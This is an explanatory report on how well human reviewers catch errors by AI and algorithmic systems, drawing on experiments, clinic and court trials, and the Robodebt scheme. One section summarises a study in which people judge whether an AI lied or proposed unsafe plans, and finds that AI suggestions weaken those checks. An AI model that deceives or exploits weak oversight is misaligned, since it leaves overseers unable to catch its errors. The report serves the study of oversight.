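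The 22% may be a small difference in marks. If teachers raised a colleague's 5 to a 7 on average, one point short of the right mark, they would have raised the AI's 5 to about 6.8. Most of the remaining error would then come from the influence of seeing a wrong number, as Zwaan and colleagues would expect, and attributing the mark to AI would add a little more.

But the extra error goes in one direction, so it does not average out over many cases. Suppose benefits software wrongly refuses as many claims as it wrongly approves. If caseworkers behaved like these teachers, they would correct the wrongful approvals more fully, and claimants as a group would end up worse off than if a colleague had made the same decisions and the caseworkers had checked them. An organisation should therefore measure the catch rate separately for each kind of error.

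### Software that gradually fails

A reviewer may also have to notice that a system has stopped working properly, which is a different task from judging one output. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI that the researchers described as 96% accurate. Its advice was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

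Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants caught 58% of the errors there. Anyone who realised this could have scored 100% by always choosing the opposite answer. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported noticing that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

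The first block has received less attention, but it shows that review can lower accuracy. The software was right 90% of the time and the people using it 81%. They must have wrongly reversed between about 10% of its correct advice, if they caught none of its errors, and about 21%, if they caught them all. If they caught errors at the same rate as in the last block, they would have wrongly reversed 16%. The review formula then gives a break-even error rate of about 21%, so these participants would improve only on software that was wrong in more than a fifth of cases. That fits the other blocks, where the software was wrong at least 40% of the time and participants did better than it did.

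Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the software's advice, and could then revise their answer. This group caught 52% of the errors in the last block, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first, although the researchers had expected classifying first to help. The group's initial answers remained about as accurate throughout the experiment, so they could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal sounds. But they grew less confident in those answers, and their confidence dropped sooner than their trust in the software did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the software.

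The hospital could still use those first answers to detect a decline in the software's accuracy. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own and their errors are unrelated to the software's. They will disagree with the software in 26% of cases if it is 90% accurate, in 50% if its accuracy falls to 50%, and in 80% if it is always wrong. A computer can count disagreements and raise an alarm when they become more frequent, without knowing who was right. None of the doctors would have to notice the decline, as long as they recorded their answers before seeing the advice.

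### More help, fewer corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes that AI models made on their own, whereas all the experiments above used errors that the researchers had planned. The project, led by Sampura Research with contributors from the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and elsewhere, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Some questions asked whether an AI had lied or whether a plan of action was unsafe, and others tested factual knowledge or reasoning. Three people answered each question under each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

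In one condition, people worked without AI, and in another, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. Sonnet's own answers were right 65.3% of the time. The effect of the help shows when the questions are split by whether Sonnet's own answer was right.

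| Per 1,000 questions | People alone right | People with suggestions right |
|---|---|---|
| 347 that Sonnet got wrong | 127 | 71 |
| 653 that Sonnet got right | 498 | 546 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, while people who saw suggestions were right 20.6% of the time. The suggestions helped people mainly on questions the model got right. A supervisor who could always pick the right source would score 78.0% by combining Sonnet with unaided people, but only about 72% with people who had seen the suggestions.

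A second kind of help had a similar effect. Google's Gemini split each question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On some questions about whether an AI had lied, the model's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right. In these cases, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked the right answer, even though the list did not mark the model's top answer. People without help recognised the danger in detailed unsafe plans in 89.7% of cases, compared with 81.2% for people with suggestions and 84.9% for people with the second kind of help.

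The study has weaknesses that the trials with doctors do not. The conditions ran as separate studies, and the records do not show that people were randomly assigned to them. Only 11 people judged the plans without help, so two or three unusually careful people could account for much of the difference on the plans. Sonnet's benchmark answers also sometimes differed from its suggestions. On some factual questions, for example, the benchmark version could search the web but the assistant could not, and accuracy with suggestions fell by 26 points.

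Small choices in the analysis can also produce misleading results. For one dataset, an early version of Shi and colleagues' analysis had about seven answers per question from unaided people and about three from people with help. A vote among seven is usually more accurate than a vote among three, so the unaided group looked better than it was. The team removed the extra answers, and the fall in corrections appears with both kinds of help, so the fall is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

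An unaided person's mistakes overlap less with a model's than another model's do. In this study, the correlation was 0.41 between human and AI errors, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. Showing the person the model's answers makes their mistakes less independent of the model's, so an organisation that wants a second opinion should have the reviewer answer before seeing them. It should also decide in advance what happens when the two disagree.

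### Choosing reviewers

Expertise helped the radiologists considerably, but experience made no detectable difference with heart sounds. Among the Greek teachers, those under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who considered themselves good with technology deferred more to the harsh AI. Few of the teachers overall said that an AI could mark fairly. An employer therefore can't pick good reviewers by asking for qualifications or sceptical opinions about AI, though comparisons between subgroups are less certain than an experiment's main result.

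People vary widely in how well they tell faces apart, which matters when police officers or border staff check a match proposed by software. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study by Dobolyi and colleagues in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test. Six face-recognition systems agreed most with the people who scored highest. Dobolyi concludes that an average person may be no better than a given model, and that organisations need to measure each person's ability at the task.

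A reviewer's agreement with the software doesn't show that she can catch its mistakes, however. Even an excellent recogniser's approval adds little if she and the algorithm find the same two strangers alike. A poor recogniser may disagree with the algorithm more often, but many of her objections will be wrong. A useful test for the job would include both correct and incorrect matches made by the software, and would record how often each candidate catches the incorrect ones and how often she wrongly rejects the correct ones.

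Reviewers' checking habits may matter as much as their ability to recognise errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people supervising an AI agent as it wrote software. The researchers had planted a defect in the code that calculated refunds. Participants fixed the defect in 27.8% of tasks in a first round and 51.4% in a second. In 31 of the 71 tasks, they never examined the risks raised by the task's requirements. When they produced evidence that exposed the defect, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. Most failures therefore happened before participants had any evidence to judge, so a checklist that included running a sample refund might have helped more than a general request to be careful.

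### Remedies for automation bias

Explanations are the most obvious remedy, but they can backfire. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments and reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An explanation that merely sounds plausible gives the reviewer nothing to check. An article by the software company Dovetail, *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*, describes an experiment in which hundreds of clinicians used a deliberately biased AI to diagnose the cause of patients' acute breathing problems. Their accuracy fell by eleven points even with explanations. This is a further reason for a pipeline to quote its sources instead of adding a defence of its recommendation.

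Leaving out the recommendation may be better still. Shi and colleagues cite work by Jain and others in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received the evidence it had found without its recommendation. This keeps the software's advantage in searching and leaves the judgement to the reviewer, but it takes more of the reviewer's time.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has a better record than the heart-sound experiment alone suggests. *Trusting the Tool* lists it among the techniques that have reduced over-reliance. The results may differ because the heart-sound participants were classifying something ambiguous and had read that the AI was 96% accurate. A person who is unsure may reasonably defer to an adviser with that record. The technique probably needs a rule for handling disagreements. A hospital could, for example, send each one to a second doctor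 who has seen neither answer, so that the first doctor cannot settle it by changing her mind.

The most promising single result comes from a follow-up to the ChatGPT trial, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026). According to the abstract of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

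The traffic light, which the researchers call a behavioural nudge, also gave the doctors new information. Its colour came from the average rating of three language models from different families, so part of the benefit may come from other models checking the advice. Planted errors favour such a check, because the researchers wrote them into advice from a model that had not made those mistakes, and other models may easily recognise them. Language models share many of their natural mistakes, so the light may be green for those. A trial with the model's natural errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

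The two cues also appeared together, so it is unclear from the trial which one helped. The benchmark figure may have had no effect or even done some harm, since a similar figure is suspected of causing the misplaced trust in the heart-sound experiment. The abstract does not report scores separately for cases with correct and faulty advice, so the nudge's effect on the catch rate and the false reversal rate is unknown.

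The evidence that training helps is weaker. Every doctor in the first ChatGPT trial had taken the 20-hour course, and faulty advice still lowered their scores. The course was therefore not enough, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course had any effect. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a case with a chatbot. They did not reliably distinguish the chatbot's helpful influence from its harmful influence. The people who supervised the coding agent improved between rounds, which suggests that practice on tasks with hidden defects may teach more than a lecture, although they may only have learned to expect a trap.

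All these remedies are for reviewers who trust the machine too much. But Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. Seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless such mistakes can be corrected, a hospital should usually give each case to either a person or the AI alone, rather than to a person assisted by AI.

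### What planted errors leave out

The machines in these experiments were wrong far more often than a service would normally tolerate.

| Experiment | Share of cases in which the machine was wrong | Reviewers right in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 30% after the first ten | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Heart sounds, last block | 100% | 58% |
| Safety questions with Sonnet's suggestions | 35% | 21% |

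Researchers need many errors to measure a catch rate with a few dozen people. If software errs in 2% of cases, a doctor who reviews 40 cases will probably see one error or none. But experiments with more frequent errors may overstate how many reviewers catch at work, because people tend to check less when errors are rare. Tossing a coin to choose between "normal" and "abnormal" would catch about half of the errors, so the 58% catch rate for heart sounds is only 8 percentage points above chance.

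Other laboratory conditions make reviewers look worse than they are. A doctor with six written cases cannot examine the patient or order another test. The heart-sound participants knew only the patient's age group, sex, and where on the chest the recording was made. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did improve when they received contextual information about the patient. Most experiments leave out such information to keep the comparison controlled, which removes the main advantage a human reviewer has over the software. The participants also know that no real patient depends on their answer.

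At work, an error the reviewer misses may still come to light later. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis, a laboratory result may contradict it, or a pharmacist may question the prescription. An experiment that ends with the doctor's answer counts the error as missed. On the other hand, reviewers may miss more errors at work than in an experiment, because they may be tired, have a queue of patients or need to justify every override to a manager.

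Early evidence from a working service looks different from the laboratory results, although it measures something else. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers could not tell the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. They take this as strong evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. But doctors who barely read its output would have written the same notes, and the comparison does not show how many of the chatbot's errors a careful reader would have caught.

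## Trials in clinics, courts and child protection

Trials in clinics, courts and child protection compare what happens to patients, defendants and children when some of the people deciding about them have software and others do not. Researchers can measure the process (e.g. how complete a doctor's notes are), the decision (e.g. whether a judge sets bail) or the outcome (e.g. whether the patient recovers). A tool can improve one of these without changing the others.

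### A machine that checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI tool to check clinicians' work, whereas people usually check the AI's output. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and treat a wide range of illnesses without a doctor present. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes the tool, AI Consult, which Penda built into its electronic records. Whenever a clinical officer fills in a field such as the diagnosis and clicks elsewhere, AI Consult sends the record, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

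A green tick means the model found no concern. A yellow alert appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears as a pop-up that she has to acknowledge before she can continue, but she doesn't have to change anything.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The software flagged a pulse reading that she had passed over, but a person had to examine the boy to find out what it meant.

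The timing of the check mattered too. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An earlier version of the tool required the clinician to press a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors rate the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month adjustment period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study's figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

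All but one of the 18 authors worked for Penda, which built the tool, or OpenAI, which supplies the model. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the doctors who rated the visits. The raters weren't told which group each visit belonged to, which limits how much these interests could have affected the ratings. But they could judge only what the clinicians wrote down, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who records her reason for prescribing an antibiotic may get a better rating than one who had the same reason but didn't record it, even though their patients received the same care.

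Two doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 13% when doctors did the rating and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that suit a language model, in which case a similar model would overrate them.

The ratings also show that the software's last verdicts were often wrong. Doctors found a diagnostic error in about one in five visits where the last verdict on the diagnosis was green. They found one in 46% of visits where it was red, so more than half of the remaining red alerts concerned diagnoses that the doctors considered acceptable. Red verdicts were more reliable for treatment, where doctors found errors in 68% of visits, but they also found errors in a third of the visits with a green verdict.

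At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician had the tool. The tool ran hidden for clinicians without access, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) explains that many clinicians did not yet know how important the red alerts were. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The unresolved share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. Before the coaching, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small and statistically uncertain, so the study tested the software and the coaching together.

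Running software in shadow mode, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, protects patients from bad advice but also withholds good advice. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without access to the software, which had raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. In the group with access, an infant with low oxygen died although the software had recommended giving oxygen. The clinician may never have seen that recommendation, because the display was still unreliable. A hospital that runs software in shadow mode should decide beforehand whether someone will check the most serious alerts in time to help the patient.

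### What happened to Penda's patients

Better ratings do not necessarily mean healthier patients. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said in a follow-up call that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could easily be due to chance, and more than 60% of patients did not answer the call.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the tool more rigorously in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. This was a cluster-randomised trial, which assigned clinicians instead of patients to each group, so no clinician had to treat some patients without the tool after learning from it with others. The main outcome was treatment failure within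 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family doctors judged which cases were failures without knowing which group the patients belonged to.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, uncertainty range 0.55 to 1.08), but the range was too wide to establish a benefit. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the raw count was slightly higher with the tool.

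Raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions when the groups have different mixes of patients. In this invented example, one clinic treats sicker patients, and most of its patients happen to see a clinician with the tool.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1%) |
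| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Patients did better with the tool in both clinics, but the combined figures make it look harmful because it was used mostly in the clinic where failures were common. Adjusting for clinic means comparing patients within each clinic and then combining the results.

The Kenyan trial had this kind of imbalance. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at the Pipeline clinic the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the imbalance would explain why the results changed direction. Agweyu and colleagues do not give this explanation, but it fits their figures. Such imbalances are more likely to arise by chance when a trial randomises 103 clinicians than when it randomises thousands of individual patients.

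The adjusted result is the better guide because it was the planned analysis and the clinics differed. But it depends on a statistical model that accounts for 103 clinicians and 16 clinics using only 196 failures. In absolute terms, the results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The tool had a clearer effect on the notes. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the family doctors rated notes higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness when the clinician had the tool. But correct antibiotic use for fever, prescribing for malaria, and the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure were about the same in both groups. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed modest improvements. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents, not counting the costs of building and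 maintaining the tool.

The family doctors also reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts. They judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's choice justified in 284 visits. Clinicians departed from the advice at least partly in 805 visits, so even if all 284 justified choices were departures, the reviewers considered at least 521 departures unjustified.

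The clinicians therefore seem to have rejected a good deal of sound advice, and better software would not necessarily change that. But the reviewers saw only the records, not the patients, so clinicians may have had good reasons for some of the departures that looked unjustified on paper. One clinician in the 2025 study complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. Others wanted it to take account of which drugs were available locally.

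Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives to follow the advice, which may have weakened the tool's effect. Some clinicians in the control group may also have learned from the alerts during the rollout, which ended four days before the trial began. The trial's funding was more independent than the rollout's. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

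### Why trials of rare harms are so large

Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. A smaller improvement could still be worthwhile for a tool that costs 4 cents per patient, but detecting one would take many more patients.

The reason is that a trial learns mainly from the patients who have the event. Suppose each group has n patients and a share p of them would normally have the event, giving np events. Chance alone moves such a count up or down by about √(np), and the difference between two groups by about √(2np). If the tool prevents a fraction r of the events, it prevents r × np of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual standard, that number must be about 2.8 times as large as the chance variation. Solving for n gives roughly

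n ≈ 16 / (p × r²)

Halving the event rate therefore doubles the number of patients needed, and halving the effect quadruples it.

| Event | Usual rate | Reduction to detect | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2% | One half | 3,200 |
| Treatment failure | 2% | One fifth | 20,000 |
| Hospitalisation or death | 0.4% | One fifth | 100,000 |

Randomising clinicians raises these numbers, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and each additional patient adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues multiplied by 1.5 to allow for this. Doing the same here brings the first row to 9,600 patients in total, close to the 9,000 they planned for, and the last row to 300,000.

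During the trial, 31 patients in the main analysis went to hospital or died, 14 with the tool and 17 without it. An independent review linked none of the serious events to the tool. That is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to rule out rare ones. If the tool caused one additional death in 5,000 patients, it would probably have caused about one in this trial, which nobody could have told apart from chance. The team considered extending the trial, but simulations suggested it would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that the number was about 139,000.

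This explains why so many studies measure the process. In the 2025 study, doctors found treatment errors in about half of the visits, so a few thousand records were enough to detect a 13% reduction. Process measures are a reasonable substitute if a better process leads to better health, but that link needs testing. Patients' reactions can also be misleading. Of the patients who received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicine they expected. A clinic that judged its tool by how many patients stayed could therefore encourage needless antibiotic prescriptions.

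### Software that decides how many radiologists look

Breast screening has produced one of the few trials large enough to study a rare outcome. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), software scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists, and all others went to one. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk scans the software also marked suspicious areas. Unlike AI Consult, which adds a check to a clinician's work, MASAI removed the second human reading from most scans.

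The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this arrangement or to standard reading. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists using the software did 44% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

These figures did not show whether the single radiologist was missing cancers that a second would have found. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, answered this by counting interval cancers, those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88.

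The uncertainty range for this ratio, 0.65 to 1.18, includes both a sizeable improvement and a modest deterioration. But the trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a set margin. The researchers had set the margin at 20%, and the top of the range was an 18% increase. MASAI therefore provides good evidence that the software did not make interval cancers much more common, but it did not establish that they became rarer. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports the 12% lower rate as a benefit without mentioning that it could be due to chance.

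Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups correctly got a clear result. Screening with the software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. Many of the extra cancers must therefore have been ones that would otherwise have come to light after the trial's follow-up, or never. Early detection may save lives in the first case but leads to unnecessary treatment in the second. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so its results don't show how many there were of each kind.

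Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The Straits Times that researchers use interval cancers as a substitute for deaths because deaths take so long to evaluate. Even interval cancers are rare, so the comparison is based on about 175 cases among almost 106,000 women.

MASAI is compatible with the laboratory finding that wrong suggestions mislead even experienced radiologists. In a screening programme more than 99% of women have no cancer, and a radiologist can still do better overall with software that occasionally misleads her if it more often points out something she would have missed. The trial measured the net effect in four Swedish towns, Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg (*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, 2025). It used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, so a hospital with other equipment would need its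 own test.

### A judge with a score, without it, and the score alone

When American courts use an algorithm, the judge usually sees its output first and then decides what to do with it. The Public Safety Assessment uses a defendant's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received the score in a random half of about 1,900 cases. On average, providing the score had little effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

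In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) later analysed the trial to examine whether the judge's decisions became more accurate. They count two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and releasing someone without bail who then misbehaves. Selective labels hide the first kind, since nobody sees how a defendant on bail would have behaved without it. Randomisation still lets them compare the two groups.

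Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group, with these invented results.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail and behaved well | 560 | 570 |
| Released without bail and misbehaved | 140 | 150 |
| Required to pay bail | 300 | 280 |

Let X be the number of defendants in each group who would behave well if released without bail. Nobody knows X, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge alone needlessly required bail from X − 560 people, and the judge with the score did so from X − 570. The score prevented 10 needless bails, whatever X is. It also led to 10 more releases that went wrong, so the total number of errors did not change. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

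The score alone is harder to evaluate. If it recommends release without bail but the judge required bail, there is no outcome to check, so Ben-Michael and colleagues can calculate only a range for its error rate. They found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made them less accurate.

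This seems to conflict with the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm did much better than judges, but the two studies tested different software on different decisions in different courts. Kleinberg's algorithm was a machine-learning model trained on a large set of cases, while the Wisconsin score adds up points for a few facts. The trial is good evidence against replacing this judge with this score, and weaker evidence about other software. The comparison of the judge with and without the score also depends on how much the judge used it, because even an excellent score can't improve the decisions of a judge who ignores it.

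### A score for reports of child abuse

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, child-protection workers must decide whether to investigate, often after only a short phone call. Grimon and Mills ran a trial in Colorado (*The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection*, 2022) in which teams of workers saw a computer-generated risk score for a random subset of their cases. The score was based on administrative records about the family, and the workers could overrule it.

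Among more than 4,500 children, the rate of hospital visits for injuries was roughly 30% lower where the workers had access to the score. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigates the family, so this outcome avoids the selective labels that would affect measures such as confirmed abuse.

Notes from the team discussions suggest that workers paid more attention to other details of the report because the score already summarised the family's history. This may explain the improvement, which did not seem to come simply from investigating the families with the highest scores. A record of overrides would not have shown this effect, because it counts only how often workers agreed with the software. If the explanation is right, an agency that required its workers to follow the score might lose the benefit.

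The explanation is less certain than the trial's main result because the researchers randomised access to the score, not how the teams discussed it. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Injuries serious enough to need hospital treatment are uncommon, and in a trial with few events an effect has to look large to be distinguished from chance, so a second trial would probably find a smaller one.

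### Who checks whom, and what happens when the check fails

| Trial | Division of work | Process | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, 2026 | Software checks the clinician | Better notes | Little change for the conditions measured | No clear change in treatment failures |
| MASAI | Software chooses one or two radiologists | 44% less reading | More cancers found | Interval cancers not much more common, possibly rarer |
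| Pretrial score | Judge decides with or without a score | Not the main focus | Little change in bail | Little change in defendants' behaviour |
| Child protection | Workers decide with or without a score | Discussions apparently shifted to other details | Workers did not simply follow the score | Roughly 30% fewer hospital visits for injuries |

A software error has different consequences in each of these arrangements. If AI Consult overlooks a wrong prescription, patients get the treatment they would have received without the tool, unless the clinician has become careless because she relies on it to catch her mistakes. If the MASAI software gives a low score to a scan that shows a cancer, the scan is not read by a second radiologist, who might have found it. A judge who would have decided correctly without a risk score can decide wrongly after seeing one that is wrong.

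An organisation can justify adding a machine that checks people's work with weaker evidence than it would need for one that replaces a human check. Before adding a machine as a check, it mainly needs to know how much time the false alarms take and whether people become less careful. To remove a human reader, it needs evidence that outcomes do not get worse, which in breast screening required a trial of almost 106,000 women.

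None of these trials left a real decision entirely to software. A clinician saw every patient in Kenya, and at least one radiologist read every scan in Sweden. Gommers said in a statement quoted by The Straits Times that the results do not support replacing health-care professionals with AI. The trials measured the effects of adding software to people's work or reducing the number of people involved. Only the Wisconsin analysis estimates what would happen without a person, and it does so by calculation.

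A screening programme could check its low-score scans by sending a random 2% of them to a second radiologist. But with 6 or fewer cancers per 1,000 women, 1,000 extra readings might find one missed cancer or none, so the programme would have to count missed cancers for years.

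## Records of systems in use: overrides that helped, harmed or never came

All the trials kept a person in each decision. Some governments have removed people from decisions, and others have kept officials who did not prevent harm. Inquiries, audits, court cases and agencies' own files record what happened. In a few services, researchers have also worked out whether people were right to overrule the software.

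### Robodebt: from a mismatch to a debt

In Australia, many benefits depend on a recipient's fortnightly earnings, which the recipient reports as they go. Employers also report earnings to the tax office, but they need not say when in the financial year a person worked. For years, the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of figures to find people it might have overpaid. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, it used the employers' figures to calculate debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, examined how this happened. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a legal blog post, reproduces much of the inquiry's overview.

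Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then earns nothing for the next 13 and claims benefit. She reports all of this correctly. The software divides her total earnings of A$26,000 by 26 and attributes A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those on benefit. Under a rule invented for this example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, so earnings of A$1,000 would entitle her to only A$50. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The scheme's 10% penalty raises the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

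The annual total is correct, but it does not show when she earned the money. If the employer had given her exact employment dates, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight she worked and nothing to the others, and she would have had no debt. Averaging would also have been harmless for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the Commission, points out that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic and tax years differ. The rule was therefore least reliable for people who needed benefit for only part of a year.

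Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two figures only prompted an investigation. Compliance officers picked about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle it, asked the employer for details of each payment. Under Robodebt, the department assumed that a debt existed unless the recipient went online and disproved it. The predicted savings depended on keeping officers out of the process, so staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. By late 2016, the department was sending 20,000 letters a week.

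The scheme in effect made recipients review its figures. They knew when they had worked, but they had to prove it for periods up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months and some employers had closed. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have foreseen that most people would not correct its figures. Others logged on and confirmed the annual total, which was right, without any warning that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Some of them may have owed something.

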